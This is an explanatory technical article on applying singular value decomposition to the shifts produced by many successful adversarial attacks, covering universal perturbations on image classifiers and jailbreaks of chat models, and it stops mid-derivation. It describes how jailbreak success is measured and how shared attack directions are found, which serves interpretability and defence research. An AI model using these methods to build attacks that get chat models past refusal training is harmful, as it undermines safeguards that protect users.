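# Extracting a shared direction from many successful attacks with singular value decomposition, and judging what it means

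## Attacks, representation shifts and singular value decomposition

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a change to its input or internal state that makes it produce an output its developers wanted to prevent. Researchers who have collected many successful attacks on one network often look for something the attacks have in common. One method is to record how each attack shifts the network's internal state, write these shifts as the rows of a matrix, and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra technique that finds, among other things, the single direction that best fits all the rows. Analysts have used such directions to detect attacks, weaken them, and argue that attacks that look unrelated work in a similar way inside the network.

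### Activations and successful attacks

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual geometric picture, in which each layer has a space with one dimension per neuron and the activations for an input are a point in that space. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then has a vector of d numbers for every token, where d is often in the thousands. Analysts who want one vector per prompt usually take the last token's, because the network computes it from the whole prompt.

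The definition of a successful attack depends on the kind of network. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, added a single faint pattern to every image and measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changed. An attack on a chat model succeeds when the model complies with a request it should refuse. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, define a jailbreak as a change to the prompt that gets a harmful response the model had previously refused to give.

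Compliance is harder to score than a label because somebody has to read the answer. Ball and colleagues tried 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests and had two other language models judge the replies. An attack that appends an optimised string of characters succeeded in 86% of cases on one chat model, Vicuna 13B, but in only 13% on another, MPT 7B, so whether an attack succeeds depends on the model. The automatic scores also needed checking. One type of jailbreak scored 85% on Qwen1.5 14B, but the researchers read the replies and found that the model had often just repeated the question.

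### From one attack to one shift

Suppose an analyst runs the same request through the network twice, once with the attack and once without, and reads off the activations at the same layer and token position. Subtracting one vector from the other gives the representation shift of that example:

shift = activations with the attack − activations without it

Ball and colleagues computed this difference at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. For models that accept both images and text, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, kept the harmful text fixed and subtracted the activations without the image from those with it. They report that attaching even a blank image raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% on one set of harmful prompts.

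*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) also applies SVD to representation shifts, but it uses the term for the difference between a model before and after safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches it to refuse, so no attack is involved. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) use a more similar subtraction in *JBShield*, a defence for chat models. They subtract the activations for a harmful prompt from those for a jailbreak prompt, but they pair the two at random, so each difference also contains whatever separates two unrelated requests.

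### Why analysts aggregate

Even a carefully matched shift is a mixture. An image that pushes a model towards compliance also brings in its ordinary visual content, and Wei and colleagues point out that the total shift carries both. A simple model makes the problem explicit. Write the shift of example i as

dᵢ = sᵢw + rᵢ

where w is a direction common to all the attacks, sᵢ is how far example i moves along it, and rᵢ is everything peculiar to that example. Nobody can read w off a single dᵢ. Over many examples the remainders should partly cancel. If they are unrelated to one another and average to zero, the length of their mean shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred examples cut it to about a tenth of the typical remainder.

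The simplest way to use this is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of one group from that of another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes it as a widely used technique for finding the direction that separates two sets of prompts. For paired examples, the result equals the average shift, because subtracting the averages gives the same result as averaging the differences within each pair.

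The choice of groups to compare still matters. For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues averaged the difference between prompts with and without it. Wei and colleagues instead grouped harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered them, then subtracted the average for the refused inputs from the average for the answered ones.

Aggregation keeps whatever the examples share, which may include features unrelated to why the attacks work. If every attack wraps the request in the same long template, every shift will reflect the template's length and tone, and adding more such examples will not average these effects out.

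### What singular value decomposition computes

Stack n shifts, each with d coordinates, as the rows of an n × d matrix. This is the shift matrix, D. Now choose any unit vector v (a vector of length one) and project each row onto it. The projection measures how far that example moved along v, forwards or backwards. Square the projections and add them up. The top singular vector, v1, is the unit vector for which this sum is largest:

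v1 = the unit vector v that maximises ‖Dv‖²

The textbook chapter *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* finds the same vector by choosing the line through the origin with the smallest sum of squared perpendicular distances to the rows. By Pythagoras, a row's squared length is its squared projection onto the line plus its squared distance from it. The row lengths are fixed, so maximizing the sum of squared projections also minimizes the sum of squared distances.

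The first singular value, σ1, is the length of Dv1, and its square is the maximised sum. The second singular vector, v2, maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to v1, and each later vector does so among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Because the procedure forces v2 to be perpendicular to v1, v2 need not correspond to a second mechanism in the network.

The squares of all the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of D, an identity that the University of Edinburgh's *Best-fit Subspaces and Singular Value Decomposition (1)* (2019) proves in a few lines. That total is a natural yardstick for σ1². The energy share is

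energy share = σ1² / (σ1² + σ2² + σ3² + …)

and it is the fraction of all the squared movement in the matrix that lies along v1.

For example, suppose the matrix has two shifts as its rows, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their squared projections onto the horizontal direction (1, 0) are 4 and 1, which sum to 5. Their projections onto the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 are both 3/√2, so the squares are 4.5 each and sum to 9. No direction gives a larger sum, so the diagonal is v1 and σ1² = 9. The squared entries of the matrix sum to 10, so σ2² = 1 and the energy share of v1 is 0.9. The average shift, (1.5, 1.5), lies along the same diagonal.

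Then a third attack arrives with the shift (2, −2).

| Shift | Squared length | Squared projection on the diagonal | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, −2) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum of the first two | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Sum of all three | 18 | 9 | 9 |

Every direction in the plane, including the diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it, now collects 9. The energy share has dropped to 0.5 and v1 is no longer unique, although software will still return one. The average is still well defined, at (5/3, 1/3), but it does not closely resemble any of the three attacks.

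The example also shows that an energy share has a minimum, which is one half with two non-zero singular values and 1/r with r of them. A matrix has at most as many non-zero singular values as it has rows, so an energy share of 0.2 is the lowest possible for five shifts but may be remarkable for five hundred.

The sign of v1 is arbitrary because v1 and −v1 give the same squared projections, so the calculation alone does not show which way the attacks push. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering language models, resolves this by comparing the average projections of the two groups and flipping the vector if they are in the wrong order. A second problem arises with principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of SVD that normally subtracts the average row first. Applying this centred PCA to a shift matrix can remove the movement that the attacks share. *A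 Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that when every pair differs by the same constant vector, the average difference recovers that vector exactly, whereas PCA finds the direction of greatest variance.

Zhang and colleagues take differences between last-token activations, stack them as the rows of a matrix, and run an SVD that keeps only the first component. They treat the resulting vector as a "concept" and interpret it by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary by its alignment with the vector. For jailbreaks, the high-scoring tokens often include words of assent such as "sure" and "yes". These tokens suggest what the vector represents, but they do not by themselves establish that the model uses it for anything.

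### The linear representation hypothesis

Interpreting a singular vector as a concept requires an assumption beyond linear algebra, the linear representation hypothesis. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) describes this as the hypothesis that networks encode high-level concepts as linear directions in their representation spaces. Under this hypothesis, truthfulness or sentiment could have its own direction, and an attack might work by pushing the activations along it.

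The linear representation hypothesis has become very popular, but its status remains unsettled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that a large part of the literature invokes the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. They distinguish a strong version, which says all features are directions, from a weak version, which says some are. Researchers have found evidence against the strong version in language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover.

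Their remedy is to state the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data at a time. Such detail matters because how well linear classifiers work can depend on the feature chosen. When trained on the activations of a network that had been trained on the board game Othello, they could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99%.

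For the shift matrix, the hypothesis is an assumption to check case by case. SVD returns a top singular vector even when the hypothesis fails, such as when an attack moves each example along a different part of a curve or when the matrix contains only noise.

### Three claims about a direction

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses. One division within that family is especially useful here. Park and colleagues (2024), as Lee and colleagues summarise them, distinguish the idea that all pairs of examples for a concept share a subspace, the idea that a linear measurement can detect the concept, and the idea that adding a vector can change it. Claims about attack directions divide in much the same way:

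- The shifts share a direction.
- The direction predicts which attacks succeed.
- The direction causes the success.

Writers easily confuse these claims, perhaps because Park and colleagues proved that their three versions coincide under a suitable choice of geometry. But that proof covers only a model's last layer. Analysts usually measure attack shifts in middle layers, where each claim needs its own evidence.

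The claim that the shifts share a direction is only about the matrix. The evidence for it is that the direction has a larger share of the energy than unrelated shifts would produce, and that it stays the same when the analyst draws a new sample of attacks.

Data from successful attacks alone cannot establish that a direction predicts success, because failed attacks may move the activations in the same way. Wei and colleagues included failed attacks. They computed a direction from one dataset and projected the shifts from several others onto it. In the middle and deep layers, inputs that the model answered had moved further along the direction than inputs that it refused, and harmless inputs had hardly moved along it.

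A direction can predict success without contributing to it. Suppose longer prompts succeed more often for some unrelated reason. A direction that tracks length would separate successes from failures, but pushing the activations along it might change nothing. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between information that an observer can decode from a representation and information that the network uses.

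To establish causation, an analyst needs to intervene by adding the direction to the activations or removing it while the network runs, and observe whether the behaviour changes. The tests are listed in order of increasing requirements. Comparison with chance requires only the shifts, prediction also requires failed attacks, and intervention requires access to the running model.

Intervention experiments also need a control, since almost any change to a network's activations disturbs it. Ball and colleagues took previously successful attacks and subtracted the average shift of one jailbreak type from the activations. Across four models, the success rate fell from 100% to below 14% on average for every type of vector they tried. Random vectors of the same length also lowered it to between 57% and 71%, sometimes only because the model's answers had stopped making sense.

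## One direction from many attacks on image classifiers

Researchers developed this method on image classifiers, where shifts are easy to define and success is easy to score. An image is a list of pixel values, and an attack adds a small vector, the shift, to that list. An analyst can therefore stack the shifts without looking inside the network. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2022 and concerns networks that are now old, but it includes a proof of when a shared direction should work. The gaps in that proof matter for later uses of the method.

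### Universal perturbations

Attackers usually compute a perturbation for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built universal adversarial perturbations, single vectors that change a classifier's label for most images. Their procedure starts with a zero vector and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current vector fails to change an image's label, the procedure uses an algorithm called DeepFool to search for the smallest addition that would change it. The procedure adds this to the vector, shrinks the result if it is too long, and moves on to the next image.

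With 10,000 training images and a length limit of 2,000 (about 4% of a typical image's length), the resulting vectors changed the labels of 82–90% of validation images across six networks. On one of the networks, CaffeNet, random vectors of the same length changed only 10%. The researchers inferred that the network's decision boundaries, the surfaces where its label switches, have related orientations around different images. They estimate that if the orientations were unrelated, even the best universal vector would have to be about ten times longer.

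They used SVD to look for this relationship. For each validation image, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed its label. This perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point where it reaches the boundary. They divided each perturbation by its length and made the results the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly.

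A random vector of length 2,000, drawn from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, changed the classifier's labels for nearly 38% of images not used in the SVD, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector and 85% for the iterative method. This is good evidence for a shared subspace but weaker evidence for a single shared direction, because the experiment did not test the first singular vector, v1, on its own.

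Other results count against a single direction. When the researchers shuffled the images and reran the iterative procedure on GoogLeNet, they got different universal perturbations, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. They also trained a network further on images with universal perturbations added, to protect it. A newly computed perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and after a second round of training the rate was 80.0%. Blocking one universal direction may therefore leave many others.

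The researchers also tested the sum of the individual perturbations, which points the same way as their average. At comparable lengths, it fooled far fewer images than the iterative vector. A likely reason is that images on opposite sides of a boundary need opposite pushes, which cancel in a sum. SVD avoids this by squaring the projections, but squaring also loses the sign.

### SVD-Universal

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, kept only the first singular vector. Their algorithm, SVD-Universal, has five lines:

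1. Run an ordinary attack on each of n test images to get n shifts.
2. Divide each shift by its length.
3. Stack the resulting unit vectors as the rows of a matrix.
4. Compute the SVD of the matrix.
5. Return the top singular vector, v1.

The algorithm's first line works with any attack that produces a separate perturbation for each image. Kamath and colleagues tried DeepFool, the gradient of the loss (the direction in pixel space that increases the network's error fastest), and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which keeps only the sign of each coordinate of that gradient. The algorithm doesn't discard failed attacks, so the matrix may contain perturbations from both successful and failed ones.

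Dividing each shift by its length gives every image equal weight. Otherwise, images far from a boundary would dominate the result because they need longer shifts. The division also simplifies the energy share to σ1²/n, because the squared entries of each row now sum to 1 and those of the whole matrix sum to n.

To use v1 as a perturbation, someone has to choose a length and a sign, and the algorithm specifies neither.

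Kamath and colleagues computed v1 from 64 images and gave the iterative method the same 64. They measured v1's fooling rate on the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs. The three lengths in the table are 4%, 7.1% and 14.2% of the average image's length, which was 450.

| Network | Method (64 images) | Length 18 | Length 32 | Length 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | SVD of DeepFool shifts | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
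| VGG16 | SVD of gradients | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| VGG16 | Iterative | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| VGG19 | SVD of DeepFool shifts | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| VGG19 | SVD of gradients | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| VGG19 | Iterative | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| ResNet50 | SVD of DeepFool shifts | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50 | SVD of gradients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| ResNet50 | Iterative | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

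In every case, SVD of the DeepFool shifts matched or slightly beat the iterative method. SVD of the FGSM shifts did a little worse, with a fooling rate that never exceeded the iterative method's.

The comparison is less favourable to SVD than it looks, because the iterative method improves with more images. With 10,000 images, it fooled 90.3% of validation images on VGG-16 at about 4% of the typical image length. SVD-Universal reached only 37% even at 14.2%, although the two papers scale pixels differently, so their lengths do not correspond exactly. The gap exists because the direction that best fits the shifts is not the one that fools the most images. More data would probably not have closed it, since Kamath and colleagues found that 128 or 1,024 images gave about the same fooling rates as 64. They also prove a bound on the sample size needed to estimate v1, but 64 images seem to have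 been enough here.

### When a shared direction should work

Theorem 1 of the same paper relates the fooling rate to the energy share. Let A(x) be the shift that an attack produces on image x, c(x) the cosine between A(x) and v1, and λ the average of c(x)² over all images. Because the rows have length one, λ is the energy share that v1 would have with unlimited images.

Choose a threshold δ between 0 and √λ, and call an image aligned if c(x) is at least δ in absolute value. Let p be the share of images that are aligned. A squared cosine is at most 1 for an aligned image and at most δ² for any other, so

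λ ≤ p + δ²(1 − p)

and rearranging gives a limit on the share of images that are not aligned:

1 − p ≤ (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²)

Suppose we push every image a distance ε/δ along v1, where ε is the length of the longest shift. For an aligned image, the component of this push along the image's own shift has length at least (ε/δ) × δ = ε. So if the sign is right, the push moves the image at least as far in that direction as the original attack did.

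The proof then assumes that any such push changes the label. Every image that is aligned and that the original attack fooled is then fooled by the push along v1 too. At worst, all of the unaligned images were ones that the original attack had fooled, which gives

fooling rate ≥ success rate of the attack − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²)

Suppose the attack succeeds on 95% of images, λ is 0.9 and δ is 0.5. The subtracted term is 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13, so the guaranteed fooling rate is about 0.82. The push has to be twice as long as the longest individual shift.

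With the same attack but λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, the subtracted term is 0.8/0.84, or about 0.952, so the bound falls just below zero and guarantees nothing. A smaller δ helps only a little, because the subtracted term always exceeds 1 − λ, which is 0.8 here. The guarantee stays below 0.15, while the push keeps getting longer as δ shrinks. Since ε is the length of the longest shift, a single image that is unusually hard to fool also lengthens the push for every image.

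For the theorem to be useful, λ must be larger than the attack's failure rate, usually much larger. Kamath and colleagues plot singular values that fall steeply, but they give no figure for λ. A steep fall does not guarantee a large λ, because the first singular value can be several times the second while v1 still holds a small share of the energy. Even if the bound is below zero, v1 may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

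### The missing sign

The proof has a gap. It uses the absolute value of c(x) to decide which images are aligned, then concludes that both +v1 and −v1, scaled to length ε/δ, change the label of every aligned image on which the attack succeeded. But it shows this for only one sign on each image, +v1 when c(x) is positive and −v1 when it is negative.

The argument can still support a weaker conclusion. Each of these images changes its label under +v1, −v1 or both, so the two fooling rates add up to at least the bound. The higher rate is therefore only guaranteed to be at least half the bound, or about 0.41 instead of 0.82 in the first example.

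An example from *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this loss can happen. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes, the boundary is flat, so the smallest perturbation for every image lies along the same line and λ is 1. An attack that always succeeds satisfies all the assumptions of Kamath and colleagues' theorem, which then gives a fooling rate of 100%. But any fixed vector that pushes one class towards the boundary pushes the other away from it, so it can fool only half of the images. The 2017 paper calls a direction universal if it fools most images when the sign can be chosen for each image, and a vector universal if it fools most images with one fixed sign.

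An analyst should therefore test both signs and report them separately. It may also help to treat each class separately. In the linear example, all the images of one class need the same sign, so this solves the problem. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed one perturbation per class directly from the network's weights and reported fooling rates of 34–51% on five ImageNet networks.

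In their results, the fooling rate also varied widely between classes. On VGG-16 it averaged 46%, but it was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and above 80% for 37 of them.

### The half-space assumption

The theorem connects v1 to the network's behaviour by assuming that a push changes an image's label whenever it moves the image at least as far in the direction of that image's own attack as the attack did. These pushes fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat surface, so this is the half-space assumption.

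The theorem's assumption is most plausible for DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point on the boundary, so its shift is roughly perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary is also flat nearby, whether the image crosses it depends only on how far the image moves in the direction of the shift. A shift from FGSM need not be perpendicular to the boundary, so the theorem fits FGSM less well.

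Kamath and colleagues defend the assumption as reasonable in a small neighbourhood of each image, but the theorem applies it to a push of length ε/δ, longer than every individual shift. Over that distance, a boundary that is flat close to the image may curve, or the push may carry the image into yet another region.

In support, they cite the 2017 analysis, which found that the boundaries of deep networks tend to curve towards the images along certain shared directions. This curvature makes an image easier to push across the boundary, so it favours the half-space assumption. But the same analysis also weakens the case for relying on the shift matrix. In a flat model, small universal perturbations exist when the perpendiculars to the boundary lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues judged that this could not fully explain how vulnerable real networks are, because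 the perpendiculars typically spread over more dimensions than there are classes. Their alternative theorem relies on shared curvature and assumes nothing about the perpendiculars. A network could therefore have a small universal perturbation even if an SVD of its smallest shifts found no dominant direction.

Gupta and colleagues put more weight on the flatness of the boundaries between classes. They fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries between pairs of digits in a network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The fit was good for 38 of 81 boundaries, with a predicted R² of at least 0.9. They describe the boundaries as largely linear on this basis, which seems generous because fewer than half fit well and the network was small.

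These results don't necessarily hold for the activations of a language model. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips an image's label, so the change is closely tied to the flip. A jailbreak prompt shifts the activations in ways that depend on all of its wording, including parts that may not contribute to the jailbreak.

### A network with little to share

Gupta and colleagues also found a case in which the shared structure largely disappears. They stacked FGSM perturbations for MNIST test images and compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images to learn to resist attacks. For each network, they drew random vectors from the subspace spanned by the first five singular vectors and tested them on images left out of the SVD.

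In the ordinary network, the singular values fell quickly, and the random vectors fooled the network on 36% of images on average. In the adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly, and the random vectors fooled the network on only 1.7% of images. None of the adversarially trained network's 81 boundaries had a predicted R² of 0.9 or more. The v1 from such a network would probably make a poor universal perturbation.

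Gupta and colleagues conclude that the individual perturbations of the adversarially trained network have no shared direction. The slower fall in the singular values supports only the weaker claim that they share less. The low fooling rate is harder to interpret, because adversarial training also makes the network harder to fool on each image individually. In terms of Theorem 1, adversarial training can lower both the success rate of the original attack and λ, and the 1.7% fooling rate could reflect either or both. A cleaner test would lengthen the perturbations until the individual attacks succeeded equally often on both networks, and then compare the shared directions.

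### Gradients and Jacobians instead of shifts

The distance to the boundary is central to the theory in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022). The paper considers a two-class network whose output f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, and it uses the gradient of f instead of shifts. A small move from an input in a direction perpendicular to the gradient there barely changes the output.

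Dohmatob and colleagues measure alignment by scaling each gradient to length one and projecting it onto a subspace. They call the subspace adversarially viable if the projection has length at least α for a large enough share of inputs. If the subspace is spanned by the first k singular vectors of the gradients, and these account for a share s of the energy, then at most a fraction (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of inputs fall below the threshold. For a single direction, this bound is the term that Kamath and colleagues subtract in Theorem 1, but it also covers networks in which several directions share the energy.

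A random subspace of k dimensions out of d typically captures about √(k/d) of a gradient's length. For 100 dimensions out of roughly 150,000 pixel values, that is about 2.6%, so the number of dimensions alone is unlikely to explain the 38% fooling rate in the 2016 experiment.

Their bound on the fooling rate depends on each input's margin as well as on alignment. They define the margin as f(x) divided by the length of its gradient, which roughly estimates the input's distance to the boundary. For a smooth network and a small enough push of length ε, the fooling rate is at least the share of inputs with a margin of at most αε/2, minus both the share with poorly aligned gradients and the share with very weak gradients. Two networks with identical energy shares can therefore differ widely in how easily one direction fools them.

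Their definition of the fooling rate allows a different push within the subspace for each input. In one dimension, the sign of the push can therefore vary between inputs, so the bound concerns a universal direction and not a fixed vector. The required signs often agree because the definition counts only inputs that start on the positive side, but squared projections cannot confirm this.

Dohmatob and colleagues computed the top direction from gradients at 1,000 examples and tested it on separate data. On small networks, including one trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the size of the perturbation. But in these experiments they subtracted the average gradient before computing the direction, as centred PCA does, whereas their proof requires uncentred gradients.

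Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, worked from the Jacobians of a hidden layer instead of from attacks. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each of the layer's outputs responds to a small change in each pixel. They stacked the Jacobians of 64 images and searched for the single perturbation that would disturb the layer most across all of them. If they had measured both the perturbation and the layer's response by Euclidean length, the answer would have been the top singular vector of the stack. They instead limited the largest change to any pixel and gave extra weight to large responses, which made the problem harder, so they solved it approximately.

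The best perturbations fooled 52% of validation images on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet50, while changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The VGG-19 perturbation also fooled 60% of images on VGG-16, more than VGG-16's own perturbation did. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is stronger than theirs, but note that Khrulkov and Oseledets searched for the best layer and settings.

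A larger singular value did not reliably mean a higher fooling rate. On VGG-19, the layer that gave the best result had a singular value of about 785, while another with a value of about 3,064 gave a fooling rate of only 52%. The singular value measures how strongly a perturbation disturbs one layer, and much of that disturbance may have little effect on later layers. The top singular vector of the Jacobians is the direction to which the layer is most sensitive, and it need not match the top singular vector of the shifts, which is the direction along which they vary most.

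### Work since 2025

In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) later applied the same method to neural networks that correct errors in radio signals. They smoothed the network's loss by averaging it over random noise, took its gradient at each received signal, and used the top singular vector of the stacked gradients as a universal perturbation.

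They also prove what this vector optimises. Let q be the gradient for one signal, and push the signal a distance α along a unit vector v. If the loss is smooth, with its gradient changing at a rate of at most β, the loss increases by at least

α(q·v) − βα²/2

The best α for this signal is (q·v)/β, which guarantees an increase of (q·v)²/(2β). Averaged over all the signals, this increase is proportional to the sum of squared projections on v, so v1 maximises it. The sign of each projection doesn't matter here because α is set separately for each signal and can be negative. A universal perturbation must use the same α for every signal, so the proof gives a reason to choose v1 but doesn't guarantee that it is the best fixed perturbation.

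On one decoder and code, at a moderate noise level, about 1 message in 1,500 failed without a perturbation and 1 in 1,200 failed with random noise of the permitted size. An established universal method raised the failure rate to 1 in 200, and the singular vector raised it to 1 in 160. The singular vector did more damage than the established method in all 16 comparisons at the two higher noise levels. SVD can therefore beat direct optimisation on some networks, though it was much less effective than the best universal perturbations on ImageNet.

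Recent research on images still uses direct optimisation. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimise a perturbation while also varying the network's parameters and the data, so that the perturbation generalises better. Attackers who only want a high fooling rate have good reason to prefer such methods, but an SVD is more useful for finding out how much a set of attacks has in common.

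The meaning of large singular values depends on what the rows of the matrix are, which is worth checking in newer papers. *SRAP* (2026), which describes a defence against face-swapping software, applies SVD to the pixel grid of each colour channel in a single perturbation. A few large singular values then mean that this perturbation has a simple visual pattern, but they aren't evidence that different attacks share a direction.

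## Choosing the examples and building the shift matrix

For an image classifier, each attack's perturbation is a row of the shift matrix. For a language model, the analyst constructs each row by choosing which prompts to run, at which token and layer to read the activations, and what to subtract from those activations. These choices can largely determine v1, and a poor choice can produce a high energy share as easily as a good one.

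### Three contrasts

Each row is a difference, so v1 can only capture what remains after the subtraction. The ordinary representation shift is the difference between the representations of the same request with and without the attack. The topic of the request largely cancels, but everything the attack added remains, whether or not it helped the attack succeed.

Another option is to subtract failed attacks from successful ones, which removes whatever all the attacks share. This requires a dataset with many failed attacks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests on five chat models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. Because each request appears under many attacks, an analyst can separate the effects of the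 request from those of the attack.

Analysts can also compare successful attacks with harmless prompts of the same form, such as an innocent question inside the same role-play template. The model answers both, so this comparison removes the template and much of the difference between answering and refusing. It can show whether the network still represents an attacked request as harmful, but it is a poor way to find what made the model comply.

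| Contrast | What cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked minus original request | The topic of the request | Everything the attack adds, useful or not |
| Successful minus failed attack | Whatever all the attacks share | What goes with success, plus any other difference between the two groups |
| Successful attack minus harmless prompt of the same form | The template, and much of the decision to answer | Mostly the harmful content |

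Harmless prompts are a good baseline only if their form matches that of the harmful prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from ordinary harmless instructions, and the probes were right almost every time on new prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then had a language model replace the dangerous words in the harmful prompts with innocent ones, keeping the grammar and length. The probes recognised only 8–37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the same innocent content in a different style, the probes recognised 83–100% as harmless.

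The probes had evidently relied on the way harmful datasets phrase their requests. Subtracting generic instructions from attacks would put that phrasing into every row of the shift matrix. A quick check is to train a classifier on word counts alone. If it separates the two groups as well as v1 does, v1 may only reflect their wording. In most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, such a classifier exceeded 95% accuracy.

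### Selecting only the successes

When analysts discard failed attacks before computing anything, v1 may describe what all attacked prompts have in common rather than what makes an attack succeed. Many discard them on the reasonable grounds that a failed attack has no success to explain.

An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. An analyst tries two versions of an attack on two requests, A and B. The first version succeeds on both requests and the second fails on both. Each shift has three coordinates. The first reflects the attack's template, the second reflects compliance, and the third depends on how the template combines with the request.

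| Request | Outcome | Shift | Projection on v1 of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | (3, 1, 1) | 3.16 |
| B | Success | (3, 1, −1) | 3.16 |
| A | Failure | (3, 0, 1) | 2.85 |
| B | Failure | (3, 0, −1) | 2.85 |

The SVD of the two successes gives v1 = (3, 1, 0)/√10, with an energy share of 20/22, or 0.91. Despite this high share, the cosine between v1 and the compliance coordinate is only 0.32, and the failures move 90% as far along v1 as the successes do. An SVD of the failures alone would give an energy share of 0.90 and a direction whose cosine with v1 is 0.95.

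Such a direction could still help detect attempted attacks, since it responds to the template, but it does little to explain why some of them work.

If the analyst subtracts from each success the failure on the same request, both rows become (0, 1, 0), and v1 is exactly the compliance direction. If the analyst pairs each success with the failure on the other request, the rows become (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −2). v1 then points along the third coordinate, with an energy share of 0.8, and has no compliance component. The average of the mismatched rows is still (0, 1, 0), so mismatched pairs can distort an SVD far more than a difference-in-means.

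Even when the pairs match, the part of the shift that distinguishes success may be small. In the example, it is a third as long as the template's part. If the random remainders are equally large, the analyst would need about nine times as many examples to estimate it with the same relative precision. This may be one reason analysts prefer to contrast attacked prompts with the original prompts. Analysts who use that contrast should at least project some failed attacks onto v1 and report how far they moved.

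### Successes and failures from different families

Subtracting failures creates a problem when attack families succeed at different rates. Kirch and colleagues found that the median method succeeded on 2% to 26% of requests, depending on the model, while the best method on one model succeeded on more than 90%. When data like these are pooled, most of the successes come from a few families and most of the failures from the others.

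Suppose attack family A succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts and family B in 10 of 100. Suppose also that successes and failures within each family have the same average shift, a for family A and b for family B. The average success is then 0.9a + 0.1b and the average failure is 0.1a + 0.9b. Their difference is 0.8(a − b), a direction that separates the two families but does not distinguish success from failure within either one.

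The remedy is to subtract between prompts from the same family and, where possible, for the same request. For example, an analyst might compare two role-play prompts for the same request, one that worked and one that failed. Matching requests matters because a model may answer mild ones more readily, and v1 could then reflect their mildness. A family that always succeeds or always fails provides no matched pairs, so the resulting direction applies only to the remaining families.

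### What counts as a success

All of this depends on the labels being right. The simplest automatic judge searches the reply for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as a success. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that this doesn't check whether the reply contains anything harmful or relevant. Gibberish counts as a success, and so does a reply that only repeats the question, as in the case Ball and colleagues caught by reading the output.

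These non-answers can affect v1 in two ways. Let e be the share of non-answers among the supposed successes, and let s, f and g be the average shifts for real successes, refusals and non-answers. The contrast between supposed successes and refusals is

(1 − e)(s − f) + e(g − f)

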